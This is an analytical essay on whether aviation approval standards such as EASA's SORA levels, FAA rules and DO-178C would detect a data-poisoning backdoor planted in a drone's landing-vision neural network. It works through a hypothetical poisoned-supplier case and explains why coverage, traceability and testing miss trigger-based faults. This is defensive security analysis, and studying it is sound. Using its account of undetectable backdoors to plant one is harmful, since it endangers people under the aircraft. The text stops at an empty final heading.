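# Do Aviation Certification Standards Cover Backdoors in Drone Landing Vision?

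## Camera landing, backdoors and aircraft approval

A drone that lands by camera has to find its landing place in an image, work out where that place is relative to the aircraft, and steer towards it. In many designs, a neural network finds the landing place. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from example images instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which makes it open to a kind of sabotage that older flight software is not. Someone who can alter the examples can plant a backdoor, a fault that does not show up in ordinary tests and appears only when the camera sees a particular mark. Aviation authorities approve aircraft against safety standards, many of which predate neural networks in flight. Whether those standards cover backdoors depends partly on their text and partly on what "cover" means.

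### From image to guidance command

Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, divide the work of an autonomous aircraft into sensing, perception, planning and control. One of their examples is a delivery drone that must find an obstacle-free patch of the customer's driveway without human help. Camera landing involves all four, and the neural network is usually part of perception.

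The fullest public descriptions concern runways, but the same principle applies to landing pads. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open collection of about 110,000 synthetic landing images, describes a three-stage design taken from the company Daedalean. An object detector first draws a box around the runway. Software crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds key points inside it, typically the runway's four corners. The last stage uses those points to compute the pose, meaning the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. This calculation is geometric and needs no machine learning.

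In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which uses Daedalean's system as a worked example. In that example, ordinary software filters the pose and then outputs how far the aircraft has strayed sideways and vertically from its glidepath, much as a radio landing system would. Most of the 22 functions that EASA lists for the system are conventional. The neural network performs two, and the guidance depends on both: it locates the runway and extracts the runway's geometry from the cropped image. Several of the other functions monitor the sensors, the image and the system's health, and one signals when to abandon the landing.

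If a network misplaces the landing pad in the image, the drone's aiming point shifts too. For a camera pointing straight down from height *h* with a focal length of *F* pixels, a pad whose centre appears *u* pixels from the middle of the image lies *hu/F* to one side. With *F* = 1,000 and *h* = 10 metres, a network that puts the centre 100 pixels off moves the aiming point by one metre. The formula is correct, but the error in *u* can't be detected from its output.

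Drones run the same chain on small computers. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) describes an aircraft with two downward-facing cameras and an onboard helipad detector. The detector takes 8.5 milliseconds to prepare each image, 19.1 to run the network and 5.1 to decode the output, so it can process about thirty images a second. Other designs also use learning to fly the landing. In *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters* (2026), platform detection and feature extraction feed a trained policy that controls the manoeuvre.

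### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Engineers train a landing network on images labeled with the correct answers. For Daedalean's network, annotators mark the four runway corners in every image. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those labels. The network learns what a runway looks like from the images and labels, not from a written description, so it matters a great deal who controls them.

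Data poisoning means altering training data to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists backdoor poisoning as one of several kinds. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which tends to show up in the usual performance figures. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, here a visual feature. Many authors call this a "Trojan", and the NIST glossary adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would notice the failures.

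Vassilev and colleagues trace backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack that used a small patch in a fraction of the training images. They also describe two later developments that matter more for landing. Researchers have used physical objects as triggers, such as sunglasses and earrings in face recognition, so an attacker doesn't need to alter the digital image while the system is in use. Other attacks leave every label correct, so a reviewer who checks only the labels would find nothing wrong. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines backdoors in drone landing specifically.

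The condition is easy to write down. Let *x* be a clean image, one with no trigger in it, and let *y(x)* be the right answer, here the position of the pad. Let *T(x)* be the same scene with the trigger added. A mark does not move the pad, so the right answer for *T(x)* is still *y(x)*. A model *f* has a backdoor if

- *f(x)* = *y(x)*, within tolerance, for almost all clean images *x*, and
- *f(T(x))* is wrong, usually in a way the attacker chose.

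A clean test, which uses only images without the trigger, measures only the first line. Enlarging the test set helps very little. If a feature appears in one in a million ordinary landing images, a random test set of 10,000 images has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it even once, and a single error in 10,000 would look like noise. If an attacker picks a mark that never occurs in normal operation, the chance is zero.

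Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training so that the model gets them wrong. EASA's glossary gives a landing example in which images projected onto a runway could lead a visual landing aid to warn the pilot of an object there. From the cockpit this might look the same as a backdoor, since in both cases something odd on the ground produces a false output. But with an adversarial example the attacker has to find an input that exploits an existing weakness in the model, which may have been trained on honest data, whereas with a backdoor the attacker put the weakness there. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. For a landing pad, someone has to reach the training images and someone has to get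 the mark into the camera's view. This constrains the attacker, though the two acts can be years apart.

An ordinary training error involves no attacker. A network trained on few images of snowy pads may perform badly in snow, and more testing in snow will reveal the problem. EASA defines a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and aviation has decades of practice in finding such mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues do not cover design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. A backdoor straddles this division between the two fields because it enters through the development process, as an error does, but an attacker has chosen it so that the usual search for errors will miss it.

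The line is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If every training image of a pad with a certain logo accidentally had its label shifted half a metre, the network could learn to associate the logo with the shift, and it would then behave exactly as if it had a backdoor. Conversely, EASA's own example of poisoning is a deliberate attack without a backdoor. An attacker labels helicopters as aircraft on a large scale, so that an image recogniser classifies them that way. Because the attack uses no separate trigger, a clean test that included a few correctly labelled helicopters would catch the problem.

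### What approval involves

Airworthiness approval is an authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety rules that apply to it. Many small drones fly without this approval. When a design needs it, the applicant starts with a safety assessment, which lists the ways each function could fail and grades the consequences. The grades that affect safety are, in increasing severity, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic.

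The design assurance level, or DAL (EASA's texts call it the "development assurance level"), follows from that grading. It sets how rigorous development must be, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The severity of a failure depends partly on how the system is used. In EASA's discussion, Daedalean's system can contribute to failures up to hazardous when it serves as a display for a pilot who can look out of the window, and linking it to an autopilot would mean considering more severe ones. A drone with nobody on board is closer to the autopilot case, although the harm also depends on its weight and on who is underneath. For now, EASA intends to accept machine learning only where the learned components do not include items at level A or B.

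The DAL letter reflects how bad a failure would be, not whether anyone might want to cause one, so two landing models with the same DAL can face very different threats.

An applicant shows that a design meets a rule by using a means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts. For airborne software, the familiar one is the standard DO-178C. Such methods assume that engineers can specify what the software should do and then check that it does. That assumption is harder to meet with a learned model, because nobody can write a requirement for every image a camera might take.

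Part of the answer is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the machine-learning constituent is meant to work. The constituent is the model or models and their data processing, treated as one unit. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues define the domain for aircraft as a set of parameters that the data must span, whereas developers of self-driving cars build it from driving scenarios. For runway landing, Bougacha and colleagues use a domain that runs from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the landing threshold, within 3 degrees either side of the centreline. The permitted roll tightens from 30 degrees far out to 10 degrees close in. They also require good weather and painted threshold markings.

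In a discussion paper for civil aviation directors, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. That assurance depends heavily on how developers define the operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format for the ODD because developers have no further guidance on how to define one.

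An image containing a backdoor trigger can meet every condition in a system's operational design domain (ODD). EASA's worked example lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. A pad with an unfamiliar mark on it, seen at noon from the right height, can satisfy all of these. EASA defines an outlier as an input outside the range of at least one parameter, so the marked pad would not be one. It fits better under what the glossary calls a novelty, which is data that counts as inside the ODD only because the list lacks a parameter that would have excluded it. A developer could put the marked pad outside the declared ODD by adding a parameter that allows only approved markings, but something on the aircraft, or someone on the ground, would still have to notice the mark before the drone landed.

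### The reference case

A hypothetical example makes it easier to compare standards that differ widely in what they address. A company builds a delivery drone that lands by camera on a customer's pad. It needs many thousands of labelled pad images and buys some from a supplier. Someone at the supplier has altered a few of these images so that a network trained on them will misplace any pad that bears a certain mark. Unaware of this, the company trains its network, tests it on clean images and gets good results. When the drone later descends towards a pad with the mark, the network outputs the wrong position for the pad's centre, the geometric calculation converts the error into metres, and the drone steers for a spot beside the pad.

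No such incident is on record, and this case is not meant to show how likely one is. It assumes a competent company acting in good faith, because a careless one would fail for more ordinary reasons. Suppose the company keeps its training and test images apart, as Bougacha and colleagues do by assigning about half their airports to each set. This stops a network from scoring well by memorising places, but it does not reveal the backdoor if no pad in the test set carries the mark. If the supplier's images went into both sets, and the altered ones came with altered labels, the test would even count the network's wrong answers on marked pads as correct.

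Filtering the position estimate over successive frames also offers little protection. A filter suppresses errors that last only one frame, but a mark on a pad can stay in view for much of the descent.

This case covers only altered images, which are one of several ways to plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who change a model's parameters directly, or who tamper with the training code when a developer outsources training. Altered images are the easiest of these to trace through a set of aviation standards, because nearly every developer of a landing model has to get its images from somewhere.

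### Four tests of coverage

The question of whether a standard covers the reference case has four possible meanings, and a standard can do well on one and badly on another.

EASA's concept paper mentions backdoors in its glossary entry on poisoning, which lists inserting one as a possible aim of the attacker.

To cover backdoors, a standard has to require the applicant to do something about them, such as assessing the risk of poisoned data or controlling where images come from. A glossary definition isn't enough, because it doesn't require any work.

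The required work is effective if it keeps the backdoor out of the model, finds it before flight, or contains the harm when the trigger appears. An applicant might complete a risk assessment in full, conclude that the supplier is reputable, and still train on the altered images. Of the four questions, effectiveness is the hardest to judge from a standard's text, because the answer depends on experiments and on what is theoretically possible.

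EASA states that the objectives in its concept paper are neither definitive nor detailed means of compliance. The agency has also published a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, but EASA presents these as a proposal open to comment, so they don't bind manufacturers. Even a rule in force would not apply to the delivery drone in the reference case if the rule excludes that class of drone.

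A standard could also fail the naming test and still prevent the crash. It might never mention backdoors but require a second, independent way of locating the pad, and require the drone to climb away when the two positions don't match.

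## Which drones have to meet these standards

DO-178C applies to a drone only if the design needs an aviation authority's approval and the authority accepts compliance with the standard as evidence about the software. Many drones meet neither condition, because European and American regulators match their scrutiny to the risk of the flight. For example, the same aircraft may need a certificate to fly over a city but not over a field.

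### Europe

Under the EU rules that took effect at the end of 2020, the requirements for a drone depend on the category of its flight. EASA's *Guidelines on Design verification for UAS operated in the ‘specific’ category* (2023) set out three categories. (A UAS is an unmanned aircraft system, meaning the drone and its ground equipment.) An "open" flight stays within strict operational limits and needs no prior authorisation. A "specific" flight carries more risk, and the operator needs authorisation from the national aviation authority unless the flight fits a standard scenario. A "certified" flight is one of the riskiest, such as one carrying passengers. As of September 2023, the detailed rules for this category did not yet exist.

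Drone delivery beyond the operator's sight usually falls in the specific category, where the operator carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The SORA combines the danger to people on the ground with the danger of a collision in the air to give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. The SAIL determines which operational safety objectives the operator has to meet, and how robustly. Robustness combines integrity, which is how much safety a measure provides, and assurance, which is how good the proof is. EASA adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). According to EU Drone Port, many SAIL II flights within the operator's sight require less technical evidence under this version than before.

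The share of the design that people outside the company check depends on the SAIL. The table combines a breakdown published by EASA with the newer arrangement for SAIL III described in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* (2025).

| SAIL | Who checks the design |
|---|---|
| I and II | The national authority may accept a declaration, or may require an EASA report on containment or risk mitigation only |
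| III | The designer declares compliance with methods that EASA has published |
| IV | EASA, which issues a design verification report |
| V and VI | EASA, which issues a type certificate or a restricted one |

At SAIL III, the designer takes responsibility for its own evidence. It signs a declaration form for each design objective, according to sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* (2024). EASA's *SAIL III Means of Compliance* excludes artificial intelligence from the accepted method and requires a "particular compliance demonstration" for it, so a company can't rely on that document alone to declare a landing neural network safe. The document refers to DO-178C, through the EASA notice that recognises it, only as a source of additional guidance.

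SAIL IV is the first level at which EASA has to look at the whole design. The requirements come from a special condition, a set of airworthiness rules for aircraft that the existing rules don't fit. EASA's *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) covers the aircraft and leaves permission for the flight to the national authority. It sets objectives, and the applicant proposes how to show that the design meets them. For equipment and systems, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) again includes the notice on DO-178C in its references. According to Unmanned Airspace (2023), the 2023 draft pointed to development assurance at level C.

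A design verification report falls well short of a certificate. EASA calls the report's conclusion a "no-technical-objection" and states that it doesn't certify or approve the aircraft. The agency expects to spend no more than 180 staff hours a year on a project of typical complexity. It may also accept extensive product tests where a drone uses off-the-shelf parts with little record of how their makers developed them. Accepting such tests is sensible for a motor controller, but they are the wrong kind of evidence for a landing network, because a network with a backdoor passes any test that leaves out the trigger.

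EASA doesn't routinely see the training images at SAIL IV either. An application has to contain a description of the design, the risk assessment, the requirements that apply, a plan for showing compliance and a schedule. The applicant keeps the drawings and test reports. EASA and the applicant could agree on a method that included looking at the data, but 180 hours would not be enough to check every image in a large collection. At ten seconds per image, a collection the size of LARD 2.0, which has 110,000 images, would take about 306 hours.

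The requirements are much stricter at SAIL V and VI. In its *Comment-Response Document* on the proposed method for these levels, EASA answers 106 comments from 12 commenters. Several commenters questioned probability limits as low as 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic failures at SAIL VI. Commenters also called the step up from SAIL IV steep, but EASA did not fundamentally change it. One commenter wanted the text to exempt AI from particular demonstration if it had no effect on safety. EASA replied that designers may use AI, but that the method lacks sufficient guidance for showing that a machine-learning constituent meets its safety objectives. The method can only help designers show that the constituent has no effect on safety, which nobody could show for a network that steers the landing. France's aviation authority asked EASA to make early coordination on AI compulsory, but EASA left it as advice.

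The same method leaves out cybersecurity, which has its own assessment. The security assessment uses failure severities from the safety assessment, and any protective function it adds to the aircraft has to go through the safety assessment. EASA (2025) published the final version in February 2025. Its references include standards for crewed aircraft, but EASA told commenters that citing a document doesn't make all of it applicable.

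Another commenter in that exchange explained the arithmetic behind the scale. At every SAIL, SORA aims for no more than about one death per million flight hours. The maximum rate of losses of control is that target divided by the chance that a loss of control kills somebody. The commenter put that chance at about 1 in 1,000 for SAIL III and 1 in 10 for SAIL V, which allows one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III and one per 100,000 at SAIL V.

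EASA relies mainly on qualitative requirements up to SAIL IV, so a SAIL III designer doesn't normally have to prove a numerical rate for loss of control. If losses occur at a constant rate, 3,000 test hours without one would support the SAIL III figure with 95 per cent confidence, but only if later flights resemble the test flights. If the drone makes four landings an hour and an attacker marks one pad in a hundred, the backdoor misdirects a landing every 25 hours on average. If each of these counted as a loss of control, the rate would be forty times the SAIL III allowance, and the 3,000 hours of testing on unmarked pads would not have revealed the problem.

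The special condition also has a containment rule, reproduced in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), which is meant to keep a drone out of areas where it has no permission to fly. If a software development error could directly take the drone beyond the buffer around its permitted area, the designer has to follow a standard that EASA accepts. Many designers satisfy the containment rule with a separate system that ends the flight. A drone that lands two metres from a customer's pad is still inside its permitted area, so this requirement would not apply to the landing network.

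These arrangements may change. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking, lists the main drone regulations among those the agency intends to amend.

### The United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most small civil drones, those under 55 pounds (25 kg), through Part 107 of its rules. FAA's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* exempts them from Part 21, which contains the procedures for certifying aircraft and their parts, except in Category 4, one of four classes of flight over people. For Categories 2 and 3, the applicant submits a declaration of compliance under eCFR's *§ 107.160 Declaration of compliance*. Outside Category 4, a Part 107 drone has no certification project in which anyone could apply DO-178C or examine the training images.

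Some delivery drones have gone through type certification, in which the FAA approves a design against airworthiness criteria. Because its ordinary aircraft classes were not made for drones, the FAA treats them as a special class and writes criteria for them. Chemical Facility Security News (2022), a blog on industrial security, reviewed one such document. Its sections on software and cybersecurity covered the aircraft but not the controller on the ground. The blog's author wanted the software section to require manufacturers to track vulnerabilities in third-party components, and noted that the FAA was trying to specify outcomes, not processes. Both points bear on the reference case, because a supplier's images are a third-party input and DO-178C is largely about process. Even the author's preferred remedy, a published list of software components, would ordinarily name code libraries and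 not the images used to train a model.

For routine flight beyond the operator's sight, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 in August 2025. The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July, and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Until a final rule takes effect, such flights depend on what DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) calls a waiver-based system. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".)

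The proposal would not require traditional airworthiness certificates, even for some drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry consensus standards, which companies and other interested parties write together and the FAA then accepts. The manufacturer would submit a declaration of compliance, and FlightGlobal reported that the FAA would have to approve it. The standards the FAA accepted would determine what a manufacturer had to show about a neural network.

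The manufacturer would keep compliance information, test data, records of the aircraft's configuration and data on safety in service. The fact sheet doesn't list training images. A broad reading of "compliance information" could include them if a consensus standard called for evidence about data, but the manufacturer would still hold the records.

The proposal goes further on cybersecurity and would require manufacturers to protect the drone's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the phrase to include malware and attacks through the software supply chain, but not physical attacks or jamming (*Hacker No Fly Zone*, 2025). The firm adds that the proposal sets no particular standard, though the FAA expects to accept one with requirements like those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It is unclear whether this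 language covers altered training images. They arrive through a supply chain, but as data, possibly years before there is an aircraft to interact with, and the mark on the pad is a physical object. A regulator and a manufacturer could reasonably disagree about whether the clause covers the combination.

DLA Piper reports that the proposal would also limit eligibility to drones made in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and that no such agreement yet exists for drones. An American manufacturer could meet this requirement and still buy its landing-pad images from a supplier in any country.

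### The reference case by three routes

Suppose first that the company sells a small version of its drone, which carries parcels across a private site while the operator watches. In Europe this could be an open flight or one with a low SAIL, and in the United States it could come under Part 107. The company need not show an authority how it developed the landing software, and no authority sees the images. The authorities limit the flight instead of examining the network. The backdoor stays in the model, but the harm is probably small because the operator may be able to take over if the drone drifts away from a marked pad, and there should be few people nearby to hit.

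The same fault is more serious over a town, and the approval route is less certain. The European SAIL would depend on the drone's size, the number of people below and the protective measures. At SAIL III, the company would declare compliance and produce some separate demonstration for the network. At SAIL IV, EASA would review the design, and its engineers might ask where the images came from, though the published guidelines don't require this. At SAIL V, the drone would need a type certificate.

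An American version might go through type certification today, or through Part 108 if the final rule resembles the proposal. Part 108 could also remove the person who might catch the error. DLA Piper reports that operators have complained that flight coordinators would issue high-level commands through an automated system and could not fly the drone by hand. But according to the FAA fact sheet, coordinators would intervene where safety requires it. During the last few metres of a landing, a coordinator would have to notice that the drone was heading for the wrong spot and order it to climb, probably within seconds.

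Regulators examine passenger-carrying aircraft most closely. These aircraft need a type certificate, and their conventional software normally follows DO-178C. In 2024 the FAA also proposed requiring applicants for transport-category airplanes, the class that includes airliners, to identify, assess and mitigate threats of electronic attack. A certification project also gives the authority a chance to ask about training data, which a declaration does not.

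However, EASA currently intends to keep machine learning out of items at levels A and B, and it would be hard to justify a lower level for a network that alone decided where a passenger aircraft touched down. A company could more plausibly certify the network as an aid for a pilot who can see the runway. The design in the reference case, where the network's output steers the aircraft and nobody on board can intervene, is therefore most likely to fly under approval routes where DO-178C is optional or does not apply.

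## What DO-178C and tool qualification would catch

Suppose the company in the reference case applies DO-178C to its landing software, because its drone needs a type certificate or because it hopes the evidence will persuade an authority. The standard is for showing that software meets its requirements, and a network that misplaces marked pads doesn't meet them. Most of the standard's checks would still miss this fault, because they cover parts of the software that don't contain it.

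RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011 together with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls the same text ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance for airborne software, though not the only one. The European equivalent is EASA's *AMC 20-115D*. DO-178C sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them and lists the evidence an applicant should keep. An applicant may substitute other activities if the authority agrees, but has to meet every objective for the software's level (Level E has none).

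DO-178C rarely explains why its objectives should produce safe software. Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), reconstructed that argument for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*. In their version, software is acceptable if its high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs and the executable code satisfies those requirements. Most of the other objectives exist to give confidence in that argument. The argument is about correctness, and it relies on a separate safety process to ensure that correct software is also safe.

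The landing software would probably be at level C or D, since EASA doesn't yet accept learned components that include items at level A or B. DO-178C requires much less at the lower levels.

### Requirements and code

Work on requirements begins before DO-178C applies. Under ARP4754B, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems, engineers decide what the whole landing system must do and allocate part of that to software. For the delivery drone, one requirement might be to report the centre of the pad to within 0.3 metres anywhere in the ODD. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) found in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that the objectives of the previous edition, ARP4754A, are "black-box" goals, which do not depend on the technology inside a component. A company can therefore meet them for a learned component by standard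 methods, without looking at how the component learned.

The safety assessment is more useful against a backdoor than a higher software level. It should list "wrong pad position with no warning" as a failure whatever the cause, which could lead a designer to add a second way of locating the pad. A higher software level mainly means more evidence about the software, and does not require the company to find out what its supplier did to the images.

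Holloway and Graydon point out that a team can follow DO-178C and still correctly implement bad system requirements. In the reference case, by contrast, the requirement is sound but the training data contradicts it.

DO-178C itself starts with high-level requirements. Reviewers check that these requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and trace back to them. At level C, reviewers also check that each requirement is verifiable. The 0.3-metre requirement would rightly pass all these reviews.

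DO-178C calls for low-level requirements from level C upwards. In ordinary software, these are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them, but nobody can write requirements that detailed for a network that recognises landing pads. Dmitriev and colleagues propose that the company train the network as part of system development, then give the finished model to the software team to serve as the low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the same approach.

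In the reference case, the backdoor therefore enters the software process as part of a requirement. Programmers who reproduce the weights exactly, including the backdoor, meet the objective that code must comply with low-level requirements, and losing the backdoor would count as an error.

At level C, the low-level requirements must also comply with the high-level ones, so someone has to check the network against the 0.3-metre requirement. A reviewer can't do this by reading the weights. Engineers have to run the network on images and see whether it locates the pad accurately enough, which turns this review into another test.

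### Tests

DO-178C calls for two kinds of tests against requirements. Normal-range tests use inputs that engineers expect in service, such as pads at different heights and in different light. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, which for a landing camera might include a black frame, a frozen image or a pad half out of view.

A pad with an unfamiliar mark on it belongs to neither group unless somebody writes a requirement about marks. The image is sharp, the pad is in full view and the light is good. Even if a requirement said the software must locate the pad correctly whatever is painted on it, testers would still have to choose which marks to try, and they might not try the attacker's. DO-178C does not address the statistical question of how much a larger or better-designed set of tests could help. It requires tests that cover the requirements, and tests on a few hundred ordinary pads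 could cover this requirement.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage analysis is the closest thing in DO-178C to a search for hidden behaviour. Engineers run tests written from the requirements and record which parts of the code run. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this is a check on the tests and not a form of testing. One of its purposes is to help show that the software has no unintended functions, because code that no requirement called for may never run in those tests.

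The structural coverage DO-178C requires depends on the software level. Level D requires none. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision take each of its possible outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires engineers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

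Suppose someone writes the backdoor as ordinary source code that adds 100 pixels to the pad's position whenever the mark is in view. The addition never runs on clean images, so at level C the coverage report would list that line as unexecuted, and an engineer would have to account for it. Traceability could also expose the backdoor. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) says that engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, and no requirement calls for a shift of 100 pixels. A colleague reading the code might also notice it.

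A careful saboteur could make detection more difficult, for instance by moving the logic out of the code and into a table of numbers. At level D, the saboteur faces fewer checks, since the standard requires neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements, and the FAA circular leaves source code out of the approved design data. DO-178C therefore doesn't guarantee that malicious code will be caught, but its ordinary checks at level C and above make such code harder to hide.

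Those obstacles largely disappear when the backdoor is in a neural network. A typical layer computes

*y* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the layer's input and *W* and *b* hold the learned weights. The program that does this is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and it runs in full on every image. Its main decision is whether a sum is above zero. A single image produces many thousands of sums, some positive and some negative, so one image is normally enough to exercise both outcomes. The decision contains only one condition, so the stricter measure at level A adds nothing.

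Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input did so, and conclude that a company can meet the coverage objectives for a network but that the result is not representative.

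A small example shows why full coverage reveals nothing about a hidden response. Suppose that one internal sum, *s*, stays below zero for every unmarked pad and rises above zero when the mark is in view. Suppose also that the network's output for the pad's position is

*u* = *u*₀ + *c* · max(0, *s*)

where *u*₀ is the right answer and *c* is a learned weight. On clean images the second term is zero and the output is correct. On a marked pad the output moves by *cs* pixels. The program evaluates the same line in both cases, and it would evaluate that line even if *c* were zero and there were no backdoor. The coverage report is therefore the same for the sabotaged network and the honest one. In a real network, training may spread the response over a great many weights, so that there is no single term for a reviewer to find.

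Traceability fails for a related reason. The lines of the loop trace easily to a requirement to run the network, but the weights, which determine what the network does, can't be traced to anything a person can read. Dmitriev and colleagues regard it as practically impossible to map individual weights to functions, and they conclude that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. For level D, their solution is that the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. This resolves the compliance problem but gives the company no new information about its network.

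Researchers have proposed coverage measures that count active neurons instead of lines of code. Dmitriev and colleagues list several but say new methods of this kind are often at an early stage. DO-178C predates most of this work and includes none of these measures.

### Configuration control and parameter data

Configuration management tracks what the company built and what went into it. Its objectives apply at every level from D to A. Holloway and Graydon describe them as unambiguous labels for each version, fixed baselines, problem reports, controlled changes, archives, and control over both the software loaded into the aircraft and the development environment. Dmitriev and colleagues say these objectives suit any kind of data, although very large datasets may need special care.

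If this discipline were applied to training images, a comparison with the baseline should reveal whether somebody had replaced images on the company's own server after delivery. If a drone later landed beside a marked pad, investigators could find out which images had trained that version of the network and which supplier had sent them. The company could then remove the batch and retrain the network.

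But the supplier in the reference case altered the images before the company received them, so the baseline would contain the altered versions, correctly labelled and safely archived. Holloway and Graydon noticed that DO-178C's glossary describes configuration management as including a check that items are correct and complete, yet none of the configuration management objectives requires anyone to show that they are.

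The standard's rules on parameter data look more promising. A parameter data item is a file that changes how software behaves without changing its code, such as a configuration table, and a network's weights fit that description. DO-178C requires the file to be correct and complete, even at level D, and section 6.6 calls for engineers to verify all the behaviour that its contents produce. Taken literally, this includes the drone's response to a marked pad, and it may be the only passage in DO-178C that would oblige the company to find the backdoor.

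Verifying the weights by checking every input is impossible. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 different forms. Dmitriev and colleagues consider verification practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for large networks, so their scheme does not treat the weights as parameter data. This is a reasonable way to avoid an objective nobody could meet, but it also removes the objective that would have covered the fault.

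### Qualifying the training software

DO-178C covers software tools in a companion document, DO-330. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output by other means. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the qualification effort depends on the level of the airborne software and on the harm a faulty tool could do. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

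| Software level | Tool's output becomes part of the airborne software | Tool checks work, and its result also justifies skipping other work | Tool only checks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Training software produces weights that run on the drone, so it seems to belong with the tools whose output becomes airborne software. According to Pothon, that group includes code generators and tools that generate configuration files or parameter data, and qualifying one takes effort similar to that for the airborne software itself. Training software for a level C landing network would then need qualification at TQL-3.

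A company can avoid qualifying its training tool in several ways. It can argue that it verifies the output of training by testing the finished network, and so does not rely on the tool. If it follows the workflow that Dmitriev and colleagues propose, training takes place before DO-178C applies. EASA's guidance is also lenient. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the training environment needs qualification only if the applicant claims credit for it, and the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible. This makes sense for ordinary errors, because a bug that spoils training will usually make the network perform badly in tests, but a backdoor will not.

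Suppose the company qualifies its training software anyway. Engineers qualify a tool against its operational requirements, which set out what the user needs it to do. For training software, the main one might be to find weights *θ* that make the average squared error over the training set as small as possible:

*L(θ)* = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*) − *yᵢ*|²

Here *xᵢ* is a training image, *yᵢ* is the labelled position of its pad and *N* is the number of images. The formula applies equally to altered and unaltered examples. Suppose 200 of 20,000 images show the mark and have labels that are 100 pixels off. A network that located every pad correctly would have an average squared error of 200 × 100² / 20,000 = 100. A network that learned to apply the shift when the mark appears could bring the error close to zero. Training software that works properly will tend towards the network with the backdoor,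 and a tester might well report a fault if it settled on the one without it.

Pothon describes the same limit for code generators. Qualification gives confidence that "What is in the model is in the code", but a code generator should not be used to verify the model. Qualifying the training software would similarly show that the network reflects its data, which is the problem in the reference case.

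Qualification could still help against a different attack, in which someone tampers with the training software. The chance of discovering the tampering would depend on the qualification level. At the more demanding levels, the tool's developer has to produce requirements, tests and other evidence that a reviewer can inspect. At TQL-5, the user can qualify a commercial tool without any data from its developer by showing that it does what the user needs.

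A company might also buy a tool that scans training images for signs of poisoning. If the tool only checked the images, and the company did not use its results to skip other work, it would need TQL-5 at most. Qualification would show that the scanner met the company's requirements. Whatever its qualification level, the company would need experiments to find out whether it would recognise this supplier's alterations.

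### Borrowing the rules for aeronautical data

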